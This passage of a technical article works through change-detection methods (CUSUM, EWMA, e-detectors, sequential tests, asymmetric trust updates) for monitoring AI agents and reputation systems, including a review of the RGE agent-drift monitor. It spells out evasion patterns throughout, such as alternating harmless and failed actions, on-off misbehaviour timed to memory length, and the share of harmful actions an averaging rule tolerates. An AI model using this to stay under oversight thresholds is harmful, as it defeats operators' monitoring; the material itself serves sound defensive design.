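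**The operator can check the result by simulation**, because the formula assumes independent, normal scores and a perfectly known baseline. The operator replays recorded healthy scores in random order, or in random blocks if neighbouring scores are correlated, and counts the actions until each false alarm (the run length). The standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 runs estimate the mean to within about 1%. The operator can then measure detection delays by adding steps and drifts of known size to the same data. For normal data, the free software described in CRAN's *Statistical Process Control* (2025) calculates limits and run lengths without simulation, for both steps and drifts.

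#### Errors in the baseline

Error in the estimated baseline can make false alarms much more frequent than h was chosen to allow. The mean of 100 healthy scores has a standard error of 0.1σ. If the estimate is too high by that much, healthy actions look slightly worse than they are, and by Siegmund's formula the interval between false alarms drops from 940 to about 415. With 1,000 scores, an estimate one standard error too high reduces the interval only to about 720.

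*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes how to adjust the limits of an EWMA with λ = 0.2 when they are estimated from 100 observations. The designer resamples those observations many times and picks limits that would meet the target in 90% of cases. In the chapter's example, this widens the limits from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations of the moving average. Wider limits delay detection somewhat, so a longer healthy record is better if one is available.

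#### Misread actions and restarts

A CUSUM on raw scores also reacts to a single mistake by the judge. If the judge wrongly gives a good action a 0, the total rises by 0.875 and raises an alarm at once. Limiting how much one action can add, for example to 0.15, fixes this. One misread action then leaves the total below 0.25, and six ordinary actions bring it back to zero. With this limit, a real collapse raises the alarm on the second action instead of the first, and slow drift takes no longer to detect.

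After an incident, the operator may want a more sensitive test in case the repair has failed. In 1982, Lucas and Crosier suggested restarting the total at h/2 instead of zero. According to the same chapter, this cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average run length to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. Restoring an agent's permissions would be a natural time to use this head start.

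### Skewed, bounded and pass/fail scores

Trust scores have a ceiling, and a good agent often scores close to it. The distribution then has a long tail on the low side, where the monitor checks for problems. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* covers an extreme case, exponentially distributed data. A Shewhart test with limits at three standard deviations then raises a false alarm every 54.6 observations on average, compared with every 370 for normally distributed data.

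The comparison is worse for a one-sided test, because all the extra alarms are on the side with the tail. If shortfalls from a perfect score are exponential, the interval between false alarms falls from 741 observations to 54.6. CUSUM is less affected because it adds up several scores, and their sum is closer to normal. With k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ, its interval falls from 931 to 186. Both tests need new limits for such data, which the operator can find by simulation or by transforming the scores first.

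Pass/fail scores are the most extreme case. A Shewhart test on single actions must raise an alarm either at every failure or at none. CUSUM still works if it adds up log likelihood ratios. For example, if a healthy agent fails 2% of its actions, the operator could use CUSUM this way to detect a rise to 10%.

1. A failure adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61.
2. A success subtracts 0.085, because ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085.
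3. One failure therefore takes 19 successes to cancel.

With an alarm limit of 6.9, five failures in a row raise an alarm. If 10% of actions fail, the total rises by an average of 0.084 per action and reaches the limit after about 80 actions. If half fail, it reaches the limit after about nine.

### Counting events instead of time

Many security monitors count bad events in a fixed period, such as the last minute or hour, so an attacker can avoid detection by slowing down. In a portscan, for example, an attacker looking for vulnerable computers tries to connect to many addresses, and most attempts fail because nothing answers.

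*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) compared its own test with two intrusion detection systems, Snort and Bro. By default, Snort flagged any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds, so a scanner that stayed below that rate could continue indefinitely. Bro counted addresses without such a short window, but at the two research sites in the study it was configured to flag a source only after 20 addresses.

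The Threshold Random Walk test updates a likelihood ratio each time a visitor tries to connect to a new address. It assumes that 80% of a harmless visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's.

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. A failed attempt multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a successful one divides it by 4.
3. At 99 or more, the test declares the source a scanner. This limit comes from a target of 99% detection and 1% false alarms.
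4. At about 0.01 or less, it declares the source harmless.

Three failures give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so four failures in a row are enough. The time between failures makes no difference, so a scanner that tries one address an hour is detected after the same number of failures as one that tries a hundred a second.

Jung and colleagues ran the three methods on a day of traffic from the larger site. They left out worms and some other attacks that Bro did not treat as scans at that site.

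| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Probable scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Harmless sources flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses tried before a known scanner was flagged | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |

One scanner reached 369 addresses before Snort flagged it. Most of the new test's false alarms came from web crawlers, which do scan the site, and from proxies that carry traffic for many users.

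The second row of the table is weaker evidence than the first. Jung and colleagues identified the probable scanners by their high share of failed connections, which their test also measures, and they call their argument "nearly circular". They took the known scanners from Bro's alarms, so Bro could not miss any of them.

A trust monitor gets the same advantage if it updates its detector after each action rather than once per hour. However, it should not copy the fourth step, in which Threshold Random Walk stops testing a source it has declared harmless. That makes sense for a visitor but not for an agent that someone might take over later. CUSUM avoids this problem because it restarts the test whenever the evidence favours good behaviour.

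Counting events also has drawbacks. The monitor must keep a record of every source until it reaches a decision, so an attacker could exhaust its memory with a flood of fake addresses. An attacker can also mix in attempts that are sure to succeed. If successes and failures alternate, the ratio moves between 1 and 4 and never reaches a limit. The assumed success rates can also go out of date. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) re-examined the method in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because hosts and services on many networks now come and go.

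### E-detectors

All the run lengths so far depend on an assumed distribution of healthy scores. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, guarantee a false-alarm rate under much weaker assumptions.

An e-detector can be understood as a series of bets. Before every action, the monitor adds one unit of money to its stake and bets the whole stake that the agent will score below its healthy mean. If the agent is healthy, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so on average the monitor holds no more than it has put in. Formally, an e-detector is a non-negative quantity M whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations up to then.

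If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, then M is at least 1,000 at every alarm, so the average number of healthy observations before an alarm must also be at least 1,000. The same argument justifies the limit of 6.9 in the pass/fail example, since 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

For scores between 0 and 1 with a healthy mean of at least 0.90, one e-detector is

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + B(0.90 − xₜ)), starting from M₀ = 0

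This has the form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio. The bet size B can range from 0 to 10. A larger B could make M negative after a perfect score. With B = 5, a score of 0.30 multiplies the stake by 4 and a score of 1.0 halves it.

After a sudden fall to 0.30, M rises to 4, 20, 84, 340 and then 1,364, so the alarm comes on the fifth action. CUSUM needed only one. M takes longer because it relies on a weaker assumption about healthy scores. An agent that scores 1.0 on six actions out of seven and 0.30 on the seventh also has a mean of 0.90, so a single 0.30 is weak evidence of a change unless the designer knows that healthy scores vary less than that. The difference is proportionally smaller for a drift of 0.003 per action. Ignoring noise, the alarm comes on action 26, compared with action 21 for CUSUM.

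The best B depends on the size of the change. Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors that use different bets. The average is also a valid e-detector, and it reacts well to a range of change sizes.

E-detectors don't need the scores to be independent or identically distributed, but in this example the mean must be at least 0.90 at every step, given everything that has happened before. An agent that averages 0.85 during a batch of hard tasks breaks that condition. The designer should therefore set this minimum to the lowest acceptable mean, which makes small declines harder to detect.

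The false-alarm guarantee also holds whatever an adversary does, because it concerns only healthy behaviour. Shin and colleagues allow for an adversary who watches the data and chooses when and how the change happens. Their bounds on the detection delay require stronger assumptions, including that the scores after the change do not depend on those before it.

#### Early false alarms

A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm on the first action half the time, and otherwise waits for 2,000 actions, has an average run length of about 1,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors can't behave this way. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/1,000, or 5% for the first 50. Ramdas also proves a converse,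 that any rule satisfying this kind of bound for every monitoring period, including periods whose length depends on the data, is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

This matters to an operator who often adds new agents or restarts monitors, because a detector with many early false alarms would then raise far more of them than its average suggests. Counting the false alarms in the first 50 or 100 actions separately in simulations can reveal this problem.

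#### Unknown healthy behaviour

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a known healthy mean. The method measures the evidence against every mean the agent might have had all along and raises an alarm only when even the best-fitting one has become implausible. It keeps the guarantee on false alarms, and the paper works out the case of scores between 0 and 1.

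The method must first estimate the agent's normal level, so it guarantees a short delay only for changes that come late enough. An agent that is malicious from its first action produces scores like those of an agent whose normal level is low, and no method can tell the two apart without an outside standard. Saha and Ramdas's delay results also assume a single abrupt change from one stable distribution to another, so they don't cover slow drift.

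## Running a fast and a slow detector together

A Shewhart test is best at catching large, sudden changes, while CUSUM and EWMA charts are best at catching small, lasting ones. The usual solution is to run one test of each kind on the same raw scores and raise an alarm if either test detects a change. In 1977, Westgard and colleagues suggested pairing a Shewhart test with a CUSUM for clinical laboratories, and Lucas and Saccucci later suggested adding a Shewhart limit to the EWMA chart.

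Running both detectors helps most with isolated bad actions. Starting from a total of zero, CUSUM raises an alarm on a single action only if its shortfall from the healthy mean exceeds h + k. With the settings chosen earlier for 50 agents (k = 0.025 and h = 0.40), the raw score must be below 0.475. A single score of 0.50 among ordinary ones therefore causes no CUSUM alarm, although it is eight standard deviations below the healthy mean. A Shewhart test catches it immediately. A Shewhart limit wider than h + k adds almost nothing, because CUSUM already raises an alarm on any action that far below the mean.

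### Sharing one false-alarm budget

Two detectors raise more false alarms than one. If they rarely raise the same false alarm, their rates simply add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the average run lengths of the two detectors on healthy data, and A is the average run length of the pair. A one-sided Shewhart test at three standard deviations has an average run length of 741 actions, and a CUSUM with h = 0.25 has one of 931. Together they would raise a false alarm about every 410 actions.

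To keep the original false-alarm rate, the designer has to widen both detectors' limits. Suppose the 50 agents again take 72,000 actions a day and the team can investigate four false alarms a day. The pair then needs a run length of 18,000 actions.

1. Each detector gets half the budget, or one false alarm per 36,000 actions.
2. For normal scores, a Shewhart test has that rate at 4.03 standard deviations, which is a raw score of 0.698.
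3. Siegmund's formula gives h = 8.63 standard deviations for the CUSUM, or 0.432.

| | One detector with the whole budget | Each detector with half |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart limit | 0.707 | 0.698 |
| Shewhart delay for a fall of 0.20 | 1.8 actions | 2.1 actions |
| CUSUM limit h | 0.397 | 0.432 |
| CUSUM delay for a fall of 0.05 | 16.2 actions | 17.6 actions |

Dividing the allowed false alarms between the two detectors barely slows detection, because slightly wider limits make false alarms much rarer. The drift of 0.003 per action still raises the alarm on action 25. The exact split doesn't matter much. If the Shewhart test gets a quarter of the allowed false alarms and the CUSUM gets three quarters, the Shewhart limit moves to 0.69 and the CUSUM delay to 16.8 actions.

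The calculation for the Shewhart test depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, which is least reliable this far from the mean. If the judge wrongly gives a 0 to one good action in 10,000, the test raises seven extra false alarms a day, nearly twice the number allowed. Limiting how much one action can add to the CUSUM doesn't prevent these alarms, because the limit doesn't apply to the Shewhart test. A sensible first response to a Shewhart alarm is to delay the action's effects, where possible, and have a second judge rescore the action.

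### Run lengths of combined detectors

Abeygunawardana (2007), in *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, used simulation to check how false alarms add up when detectors run together. A two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.2σ and a Shewhart test, each with a run length of 1,000, had a joint run length of 510, close to the 500 predicted by adding their false-alarm rates. Adding a second CUSUM with k = 0.8σ reduced the joint run length to 384, compared with a predicted 333. The third detector added fewer false alarms than predicted because it often raised them at the same time as one of the others.

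Adding detectors beyond the fifth barely shortened the overall run length, so dividing the false-alarm budget equally is too strict for a large set. To get an overall run length of 370 with four CUSUMs and a Shewhart test, Abeygunawardana needed a run length of only 1,115 for each, rather than the 1,850 (five times 370) that equal division would require.

The next table gives the average number of observations until an alarm for one-sided tests, all averaging one false alarm every 370 observations. The changes come after the detectors have been running for some time. The four CUSUMs have k = 0.2σ, 0.3σ, 0.5σ and 1.0σ. The last column shows a set of three CUSUMs that Sparks proposed in 2000, with k = 0.375σ, 0.5σ and 0.75σ and no Shewhart test.

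| Shift, in σ | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5σ, and Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.2σ, and Shewhart | Four CUSUMs and Shewhart | Three CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 105 | 123 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 99.3 |
| 0.5 | 88.6 | 26.2 | 30.3 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 7.89 | 8.63 | 9.49 | 8.55 | 7.96 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.74 | 3.01 | 2.98 |
| 2.5 | 2.56 | 2.43 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
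| 4 | 1.13 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.39 |

Adding a Shewhart test to the CUSUM with k = 0.5σ speeds up detection of a four-standard-deviation shift by 0.4 observations but delays detection of a half-standard-deviation shift by 4. The better choice depends on the harm per action. If a compromised agent can empty an account in one transfer, detecting the compromise a fraction of an action sooner on average may matter more than finding mild carelessness four actions sooner.

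The set of four CUSUMs is the better choice when the size of the change is unknown. At every shift in the table, its detection speed is close to the fastest, while each smaller combination with a Shewhart test is noticeably slower at one or more shifts. Adding more detectors brings little benefit. Abeygunawardana also tested nine CUSUMs with a Shewhart test, and their run lengths differed from those of the four CUSUMs by less than 1% at every shift in the table.

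EWMAs show the same trade-off. In two-sided tests with a false alarm every 370 observations, an EWMA with λ = 0.142 took 9.39 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 1.93 to detect a shift of four. Adding a Shewhart test and lowering λ to 0.12 raised the first delay to 10.4 and cut the second to 1.24.

Two small demonstrations used piston-ring measurements. When Abeygunawardana added 2.4 standard deviations to the last two of 25 samples, an EWMA alone missed the change, but a Shewhart test run alongside it raised an alarm on the first altered sample. When 1.25 standard deviations were added to the last ten samples, the EWMA raised an alarm on the seventh altered sample, with or without a Shewhart test. A set of four EWMAs raised one on the fifth because one of them had a larger λ.

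All these run lengths are for sudden shifts. For a slow drift, the detectors with memory make nearly all the detections, and the Shewhart test mainly uses up part of their false-alarm budget.

### Doing without a Shewhart limit

A second test with memory can replace the Shewhart test if it sums squared deviations, because squaring gives large deviations much more weight. A score four standard deviations below the mean adds 16 to the sum, while a healthy score adds 1 on average.

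A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the standard deviation adds 0.375z² − 0.69 to its total after each score, where z is the score's deviation from the healthy mean in standard deviations. The total cannot fall below zero. With an alarm limit of 6.9, which guarantees at least 1,000 healthy observations per false alarm on average, one deviation of just over 4.5 standard deviations raises an alarm, as do two in a row of 3.4. The usual CUSUM on the mean, with k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ, needs a deviation of more than 5.5 standard deviations to raise an alarm on a single score.

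The squared test also detects changes that barely move the mean, such as when an agent starts alternating between excellent and poor work. A pair of EWMAs or CUSUMs, one on the scores and one on their squared deviations, generally performs at least as well as combinations that include a Shewhart test, for both small and large shifts in the mean or the spread. This is consistent with the table above, which covers only tests of the mean.

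The squared test also responds to good scores, so a trust monitor would need to adapt it. In the running example, a perfect score is two standard deviations above the mean, so nine perfect scores in a row would raise an alarm. Counting only shortfalls fixes this, but the alarm limit then needs retuning. A misread action remains a problem because squaring magnifies its effect.

### The adaptive EWMA

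A single average can do both jobs if its weight depends on the size of the surprise. In 2003, Capizzi and Masarotto introduced an adaptive EWMA, which smooths small errors heavily and lets large ones through almost in full. Let e be the new raw score minus the old average. In the simplest version, the average moves by:

- λe, if e is between −q and q
- e − (1 − λ)q, if e is above q
- e + (1 − λ)q, if e is below −q

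With λ = 0.1 and q = 0.15 in the running example, a raw score of 0.85 moves the average from 0.90 to 0.895, as in an ordinary EWMA. A raw score of 0.30 instead gives an error of −0.60, so the average falls by 0.465 to 0.435, while an ordinary EWMA would fall only to 0.84. After any large error, the average ends up 0.135 from the newest score, whatever its previous value. This largely removes the inertia that can delay an ordinary EWMA.

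It would be a poor choice for the published score, though. One misread action would drop the agent's score below the permission cutoff of 0.70. One ordinary action scored 0.90 would then raise it back to 0.765, so an attacker could restore the permissions with a single good action.

Abeygunawardana reproduces Capizzi and Masarotto's run lengths beside those of combined schemes. All the tests below are two-sided, with a false alarm every 500 observations. The adaptive EWMA is the simplest version, with settings chosen for shifts of one and five standard deviations.

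| Shift, in σ | EWMA | EWMA and Shewhart | Four EWMAs and Shewhart | Adaptive EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 121 | 148 | 96.8 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 36.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.42 |

The adaptive EWMA is faster than the EWMA–Shewhart pair for shifts of up to two standard deviations and slightly slower for larger ones. It needs only one stored number and one alarm limit, but the designer has to choose λ, q and the limit together.

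Sparks tried a similar idea with a CUSUM that adjusts its settings to a forecast of the shift, so it depends on a good forecast. It detected a shift of one standard deviation in about 9.3 observations, only slightly faster than the 9.4 for the three fixed CUSUMs.

*Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* (Su, Shu and Tsui, 2011) calculated run lengths for a mean that moves steadily, as when a tool wears down, and its comparisons favoured the adaptive EWMA. The formula suggests why. The gap between the average and the newest score again approaches d/λ, so with the settings above, and ignoring noise, it stays below q unless the drift is faster than 0.015 per action. The adaptive EWMA therefore treats a slow drift just as an ordinary EWMA does, and the designer can choose a small λ to suit slow drift without making the detector slow to react to a sudden collapse.

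### RGE, a monitor for long agent tasks

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies accumulation to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can stray from the task its user authorised even when each step looks reasonable, for instance by reading files nobody asked it to read. The paper's monitor, RGE, measures deviation in role (whether the agent stays within its authority), goal (whether it still pursues the user's objective) and evidence (whether observations support its actions).

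Before the task begins, a language model lists what must be true for the task to be complete. At each step, the model sorts the agent's behaviour into categories, such as "mildly unusual" for its role. Fixed rules convert these categories into three deviations, r, g and e, each between 0 and 1. A higher deviation is worse, unlike a higher trust score.

#### Four quantities and one effective alarm

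RGE calculates four quantities after each step:

- **Instantaneous deviation:** uₜ = 0.34rₜ + 0.33gₜ + 0.33eₜ + 0.25φₜ
- **Decaying sum:** sₜ = 0.85sₜ₋₁ + uₜ
- **Trend:** mₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁
- **Short average:** cₜ = 0.70cₜ₋₁ + 0.30uₜ

The term φ is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.40. When they do, φ is the geometric mean of their excesses over 0.40, each divided by 0.60. In one recorded task, an agent changing a browser's security settings departed from its instructions at step 5, with r = 1.00, g = 0.72 and e = 0.62. The weighted sum was 0.78 and φ added 0.15, so u was 0.93.

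An alarm sounds if u reaches 0.75, if s reaches 0.65, or if the monitor assigns either of its two stronger labels, "reanchor" or "contain". The labels depend on the short average, the trend and the parsed categories. A milder label, "justify", is only a warning.

The monitor's limits make the fast detector redundant beside the slow one. The decaying sum, s, includes the latest deviation, u, in full, so s is never smaller than u and has already passed its limit of 0.65 whenever u reaches 0.75. The short average can't trigger an alarm first either, because it is never more than 0.3 times s. By the time it reaches 0.20, the lowest level at which it can support a stronger label, s is at least 0.67. The trend affects only how severe a response the monitor recommends. The decaying sum therefore raises every alarm, apart from any label that rests on the parsed categories alone. A separate fast test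 would matter only if its limit on u were below 0.65.

The decaying sum is an EWMA with λ = 0.15, divided by 0.15. A constant deviation of 0.20 per step raises the alarm on the fifth step, and one of 0.10 raises it on the 23rd. A constant deviation below 0.0975 never raises it. The sum also restarts from zero with each task, so small deviations in every task for weeks would not add up across tasks. Detecting them would require a second detector that runs across tasks.

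#### The test and its results

He and colleagues built 248 trajectories, records of an agent's actions and observations, from 80 tasks in three domains: operating a desktop computer, answering questions about company filings and querying a clinical database. The trajectories averaged 7.9 steps. Eighty were benign, 81 contained drift, and 87 showed what they call pseudo-consistency, where the agent appears to make progress without meeting the task's requirements, or continues after finishing the task. They generated all the trajectories with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used three others in turn as the estimator that parses the steps.

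With the two larger estimators, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B, RGE detected drift with an F1 score above 93% in every domain and flagged at most 4.2% of benign trajectories. With the smallest estimator, it flagged no benign trajectories but detected drift less well in the clinical tasks.

The false-alarm figures look less reassuring per action. With Qwen3.5-9B, RGE flagged two of the 80 benign trajectories, which is about one false alarm per 300 steps if those trajectories were of average length. At 72,000 actions a day, that rate would produce more than 200 false alarms daily. With GPT-4o, RGE flagged none, but 80 short trajectories are too few to show that the rate is low enough for a fleet that active.

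By the definitions used here, the test also contains sudden compromises rather than slow drift. Each drifting trajectory is identical to a benign one until a chosen step, when the agent receives an instruction that changes its behaviour. With Qwen3.5-9B, the alarm came at that step in all the clinical cases and 70% of the financial ones. On the desktop tasks, it typically came one step later.

#### How much accumulation contributed

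In a preliminary study, He and colleagues tested nine metrics that score each step separately, on a different set of 216 trajectories. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen drifting example gets a worse score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50%. The best metric had an AUC of 73.49%, while scores for role, goal and evidence had AUCs between 97% and 99% on the same trajectories.

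That improvement came from measuring something different and taking a high percentile of the scores in each trajectory, without a decaying sum. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the first is calculated over steps and the second over whole trajectories. The step-level test labels every step of a drifting trajectory as drifting, including those before the change. If half of the trajectory's steps come before the change, even a perfect single-step metric would score only 75%.

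The main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation either. The published ablations remove role, goal or evidence and vary the alarm limits. Removing the goal score, for example, lowered the F1 score for drift on desktop tasks from 95.8% to 91.7%. But none of the ablations removes the decaying sum or changes its decay rate. The clinical alarms all came on the step where behaviour changed, so the latest deviation was probably enough to trigger them without accumulation.

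A recorded volume-control task shows how accumulation can help. The agent finished at step 4 but kept checking its work. The next two deviations were 0.47 and 0.38, both below the limits, but the decaying sum reached 0.78 and triggered the alarm. This is only one example. A proper test would set the decay factor to zero, adjust the limit to give the same false-alarm rate, and replay all the trajectories. This would take little computation because it can reuse the logged deviations without rerunning a language model.

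Comparisons of RGE with other monitors suggest that what a monitor measures matters more than how much history it is given. R-Judge, a safety judge, had an average F1 score for drift of 28.6% when given one step and 32.3% when given three. AgentAuditor, which reads the complete record, scored 29.5%, while RGE scored 86.2%. However, R-Judge and AgentAuditor look for unsafe behaviour in general, and He and colleagues ran them at their default settings.

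#### Tasks without a visible end

RGE did much worse on pseudo-consistency, with a median F1 score of 18.2% across the nine combinations of domain and estimator. With GPT-4o, it detected 30 of 31 cases on desktop tasks, where completing the task usually changes something visible, such as a setting. It detected only 1 of 26 cases on financial tasks and 1 of 30 on clinical tasks, which mostly involve reading, so unnecessary checking looks much like careful work.

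In one missed financial case, the agent had its answer by step 5 and then added two cross-checks. The decaying sum had reached 0.636 when the trajectory ended, just short of the 0.65 threshold.

He and colleagues argue that changing the alarm limits can't supply evidence that the environment doesn't expose. In their own tests, though, lowering all the limits by 40% raised the F1 score for pseudo-consistency with Qwen3.5-9B from 18.2% to 42.1% on the clinical tasks, and the monitor still flagged none of the 30 benign trajectories there.

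## Setting how fast trust may rise and fall

The published trust score determines what an agent may do even after a detector raises an alarm, so the rule that updates the score can itself be a defence. This rule matters most against on-off attacks, in which an agent misbehaves, waits for its score to recover and then misbehaves again.

An average can hide a steady share of harmful actions. With the faster EWMA, and ignoring noise, the agent in the running example can keep its permissions indefinitely while taking one harmful action in four. Each harmful action scores 0.30, and three ordinary actions scoring 0.90 are enough to restore the trust it lost.

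The obvious remedy is to let trust fall faster than it rises. The table compares two symmetric rules with asymmetric versions of them, again without noise. The third column shows how often an agent can take a harmful action, at regular intervals, without its trust score falling below the 0.70 cutoff.

| Rule | Delay after a sudden fall to 0.30 | Harmful actions tolerated indefinitely | Actions needed to return to 0.89 after one misread score of 0 |
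|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA, weight 0.1 both ways | 4 | 1 in 4 | 21 |
| EWMA, 0.1 for falls and 0.02 for rises | 4 | 1 in 14 | 109 |
| Cap of 0.01 both ways | 21 | 1 in 2 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.05 for falls and 0.01 for rises | 5 | 1 in 6 | 4 |

Making trust fall faster than it rises reduces the harm an agent can do while keeping its permissions, but an agent can always misbehave at some rate without losing them. It also biases the scores of healthy agents downward, because ordinary variation lowers a score more than it raises it. A healthy agent with a true mean of 0.90 gets a published score of about 0.86 or 0.87. A designer can avoid most of this bias by using the faster rate only for clearly abnormal raw scores, such as those below 0.75, but mild misbehaviour then escapes the heavier penalty.

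### TrustGuard

An early design against on-off behaviour came from Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), a reputation system for peer-to-peer networks. It borrows from the controllers that engineers use to keep a machine at a set speed or temperature, which respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. TrustGuard updates each node's trust once per time interval:

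1. The current score R is the average rating the node received in this interval.
2. The history H is a weighted average of R over a fixed number of earlier intervals.
3. The change is D = R − H.
4. The trust value is αR + βH + γD, where γ takes a small value γ₁ if D is positive or zero and a larger value γ₂ if D is negative.

One of the paper's tests uses α = 0.1, β = 0.9, γ₁ = 0.05 and γ₂ = 0.2. If a node with a perfect record behaves badly for a whole interval, R is 0, H is 1 and D is −1, so its trust drops to 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70. Without the change term, it would drop only to 0.90.

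Collecting the terms in R and H shows that the change term raises the latest interval's weight from α to α + γ, which is 0.30 when the node has got worse and 0.15 when it has improved. TrustGuard is therefore another asymmetric average, in which the latest interval counts twice as much after a decline as after an improvement.

(Srivatsa and colleagues say they want γ₁ < β < γ₂, but these test weights don't satisfy that. If γ₂ were larger than β, the bad interval in the example would make the trust value negative.)

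The penalty from the change term lasts only as long as the bad behaviour, so any lasting penalty has to come from the history, H. If H is a plain average over 15 intervals and the node behaves perfectly in the next interval, its trust returns to 0.94 immediately.

Srivatsa and colleagues offer a pessimistic way to calculate the history that weights each past interval by 1/R. This turns the average into a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. Fourteen perfect intervals and one of 0.1 have a plain average of 0.94 but a harmonic mean of 0.625. With the pessimistic history, the node's trust after one good interval would be 0.68 instead of 0.95. An interval with R = 0 would cause division by zero, so an implementation needs a small minimum value for R.

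#### What the simulations found

Srivatsa and colleagues measured the penalty for misbehaving as the long-run average of a node's actual good behaviour minus its trust value. A node adds to this penalty when it behaves better than its trust value reflects, as it must while rebuilding trust, and reduces it when it behaves worse. They simulated 1,024 nodes, with the malicious ones switching between good and bad behaviour every 10 intervals.

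With memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals, the costs were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. A memory longer than the switching period was much more effective because it still contained the last bad spell when the next one began. The tests also used different weights, with α = 0.2 for the memory of 5 and 0.1 for the memory of 15, so memory length may not explain the whole difference. In a model without these defences, the cost was close to zero.

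Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that the worst case is a node that knows the memory length and switches at exactly that interval. This seems plausible, but they varied the memory length while keeping the switching period at 10, so the reported ratios don't show how different switching periods compare for the same memory length.

The simulations also compared four patterns of misbehaviour:

| Pattern | Relative cost to the node |
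|---|---|
| Abrupt switching at regular intervals | 1 |
| Abrupt switching at random times | 2.28 |
| Random levels of good behaviour, held for random periods | 2.08 |
| Smooth, wave-like change | 1.36 |

The node's penalty was 36% higher when it changed gradually than when it switched abruptly, because its trust had time to fall while its behaviour was still getting worse. This is consistent with the earlier finding that slow drift is hard to detect, because the penalty depends on how much undeserved trust the node receives, not on whether anyone notices the change. The gradual pattern also returns to good behaviour in every cycle.

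A long memory takes up storage, so TrustGuard can compress it. It keeps the latest interval separately and summarises older ones in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. In one test, a node switched between good and bad behaviour every 100 intervals. With an uncompressed memory of 10 intervals, its trust score recovered from 100 bad intervals after 10 good ones. The compressed memory prevented this. Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a node could still erase its record over 256 intervals.

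### Whether a longer memory helps

A long rating history may not encourage cooperation any better than a short one. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models an online marketplace where a seller decides after each payment whether to make an effort or cheat. The buyer then leaves a positive or negative rating, and the site publishes how many of the last N ratings were negative. If buyers value good service enough compared with what it costs the seller, the best achievable level of cooperation is the same for every N, so publishing only the latest rating works as well as publishing the seller's whole history.

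A longer record makes each bad rating less prominent but keeps it visible for longer. In the model's best outcome, these effects cancel out, so one bad rating costs the seller the same future income however long the record is. In an example where honest sellers get a bad outcome 1% of the time and cheats 99% of the time, buyers need to value good service only about 4% above the cost of providing it, provided sellers trade often.

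The result depends on the strong assumptions that sellers are rational and respond only to future income, that buyers know the sellers' costs, and that there are only two levels of effort and two outcomes. Srivatsa and colleagues reply that the result also requires error-free feedback, and that in their experiments history stabilised the scores when some ratings were wrong. But the 2003 paper allows buyers to misreport at random, and the length of the record still makes no difference. The paper doesn't cover organised false reporting.

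A more important limit for trust monitors is that the model assumes buyers already know what type of seller they face, so ratings only have to discourage cheating. An operator monitoring an AI agent needs to find out whether the agent is healthy or compromised, and an attacker using a stolen account won't behave well to protect the owner's future income. Dellarocas leaves the case of unknown seller types for later work. The result is therefore a good reason not to assume that longer records always deter misconduct, but it gives little reason to discard evidence about who can be trusted.

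*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* also examines record length and shows that it does matter, because longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but high-quality sellers less so.

The same economic approach can even favour delayed updates. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, found that when ratings are noisy and profit margins are high enough, updating a profile once every k transactions can produce more cooperation than publishing every rating immediately. With such batching, a compromised agent could take up to k more actions before losing its permissions.

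### Later asymmetric rules

#### A rule that almost never forgives

A much harsher rule comes from Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*. Their system scores the combined data from a network of connected devices on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 as the limit for acceptable data. The weight of the newest score depends on whether that score and the running average are above or below the limit:

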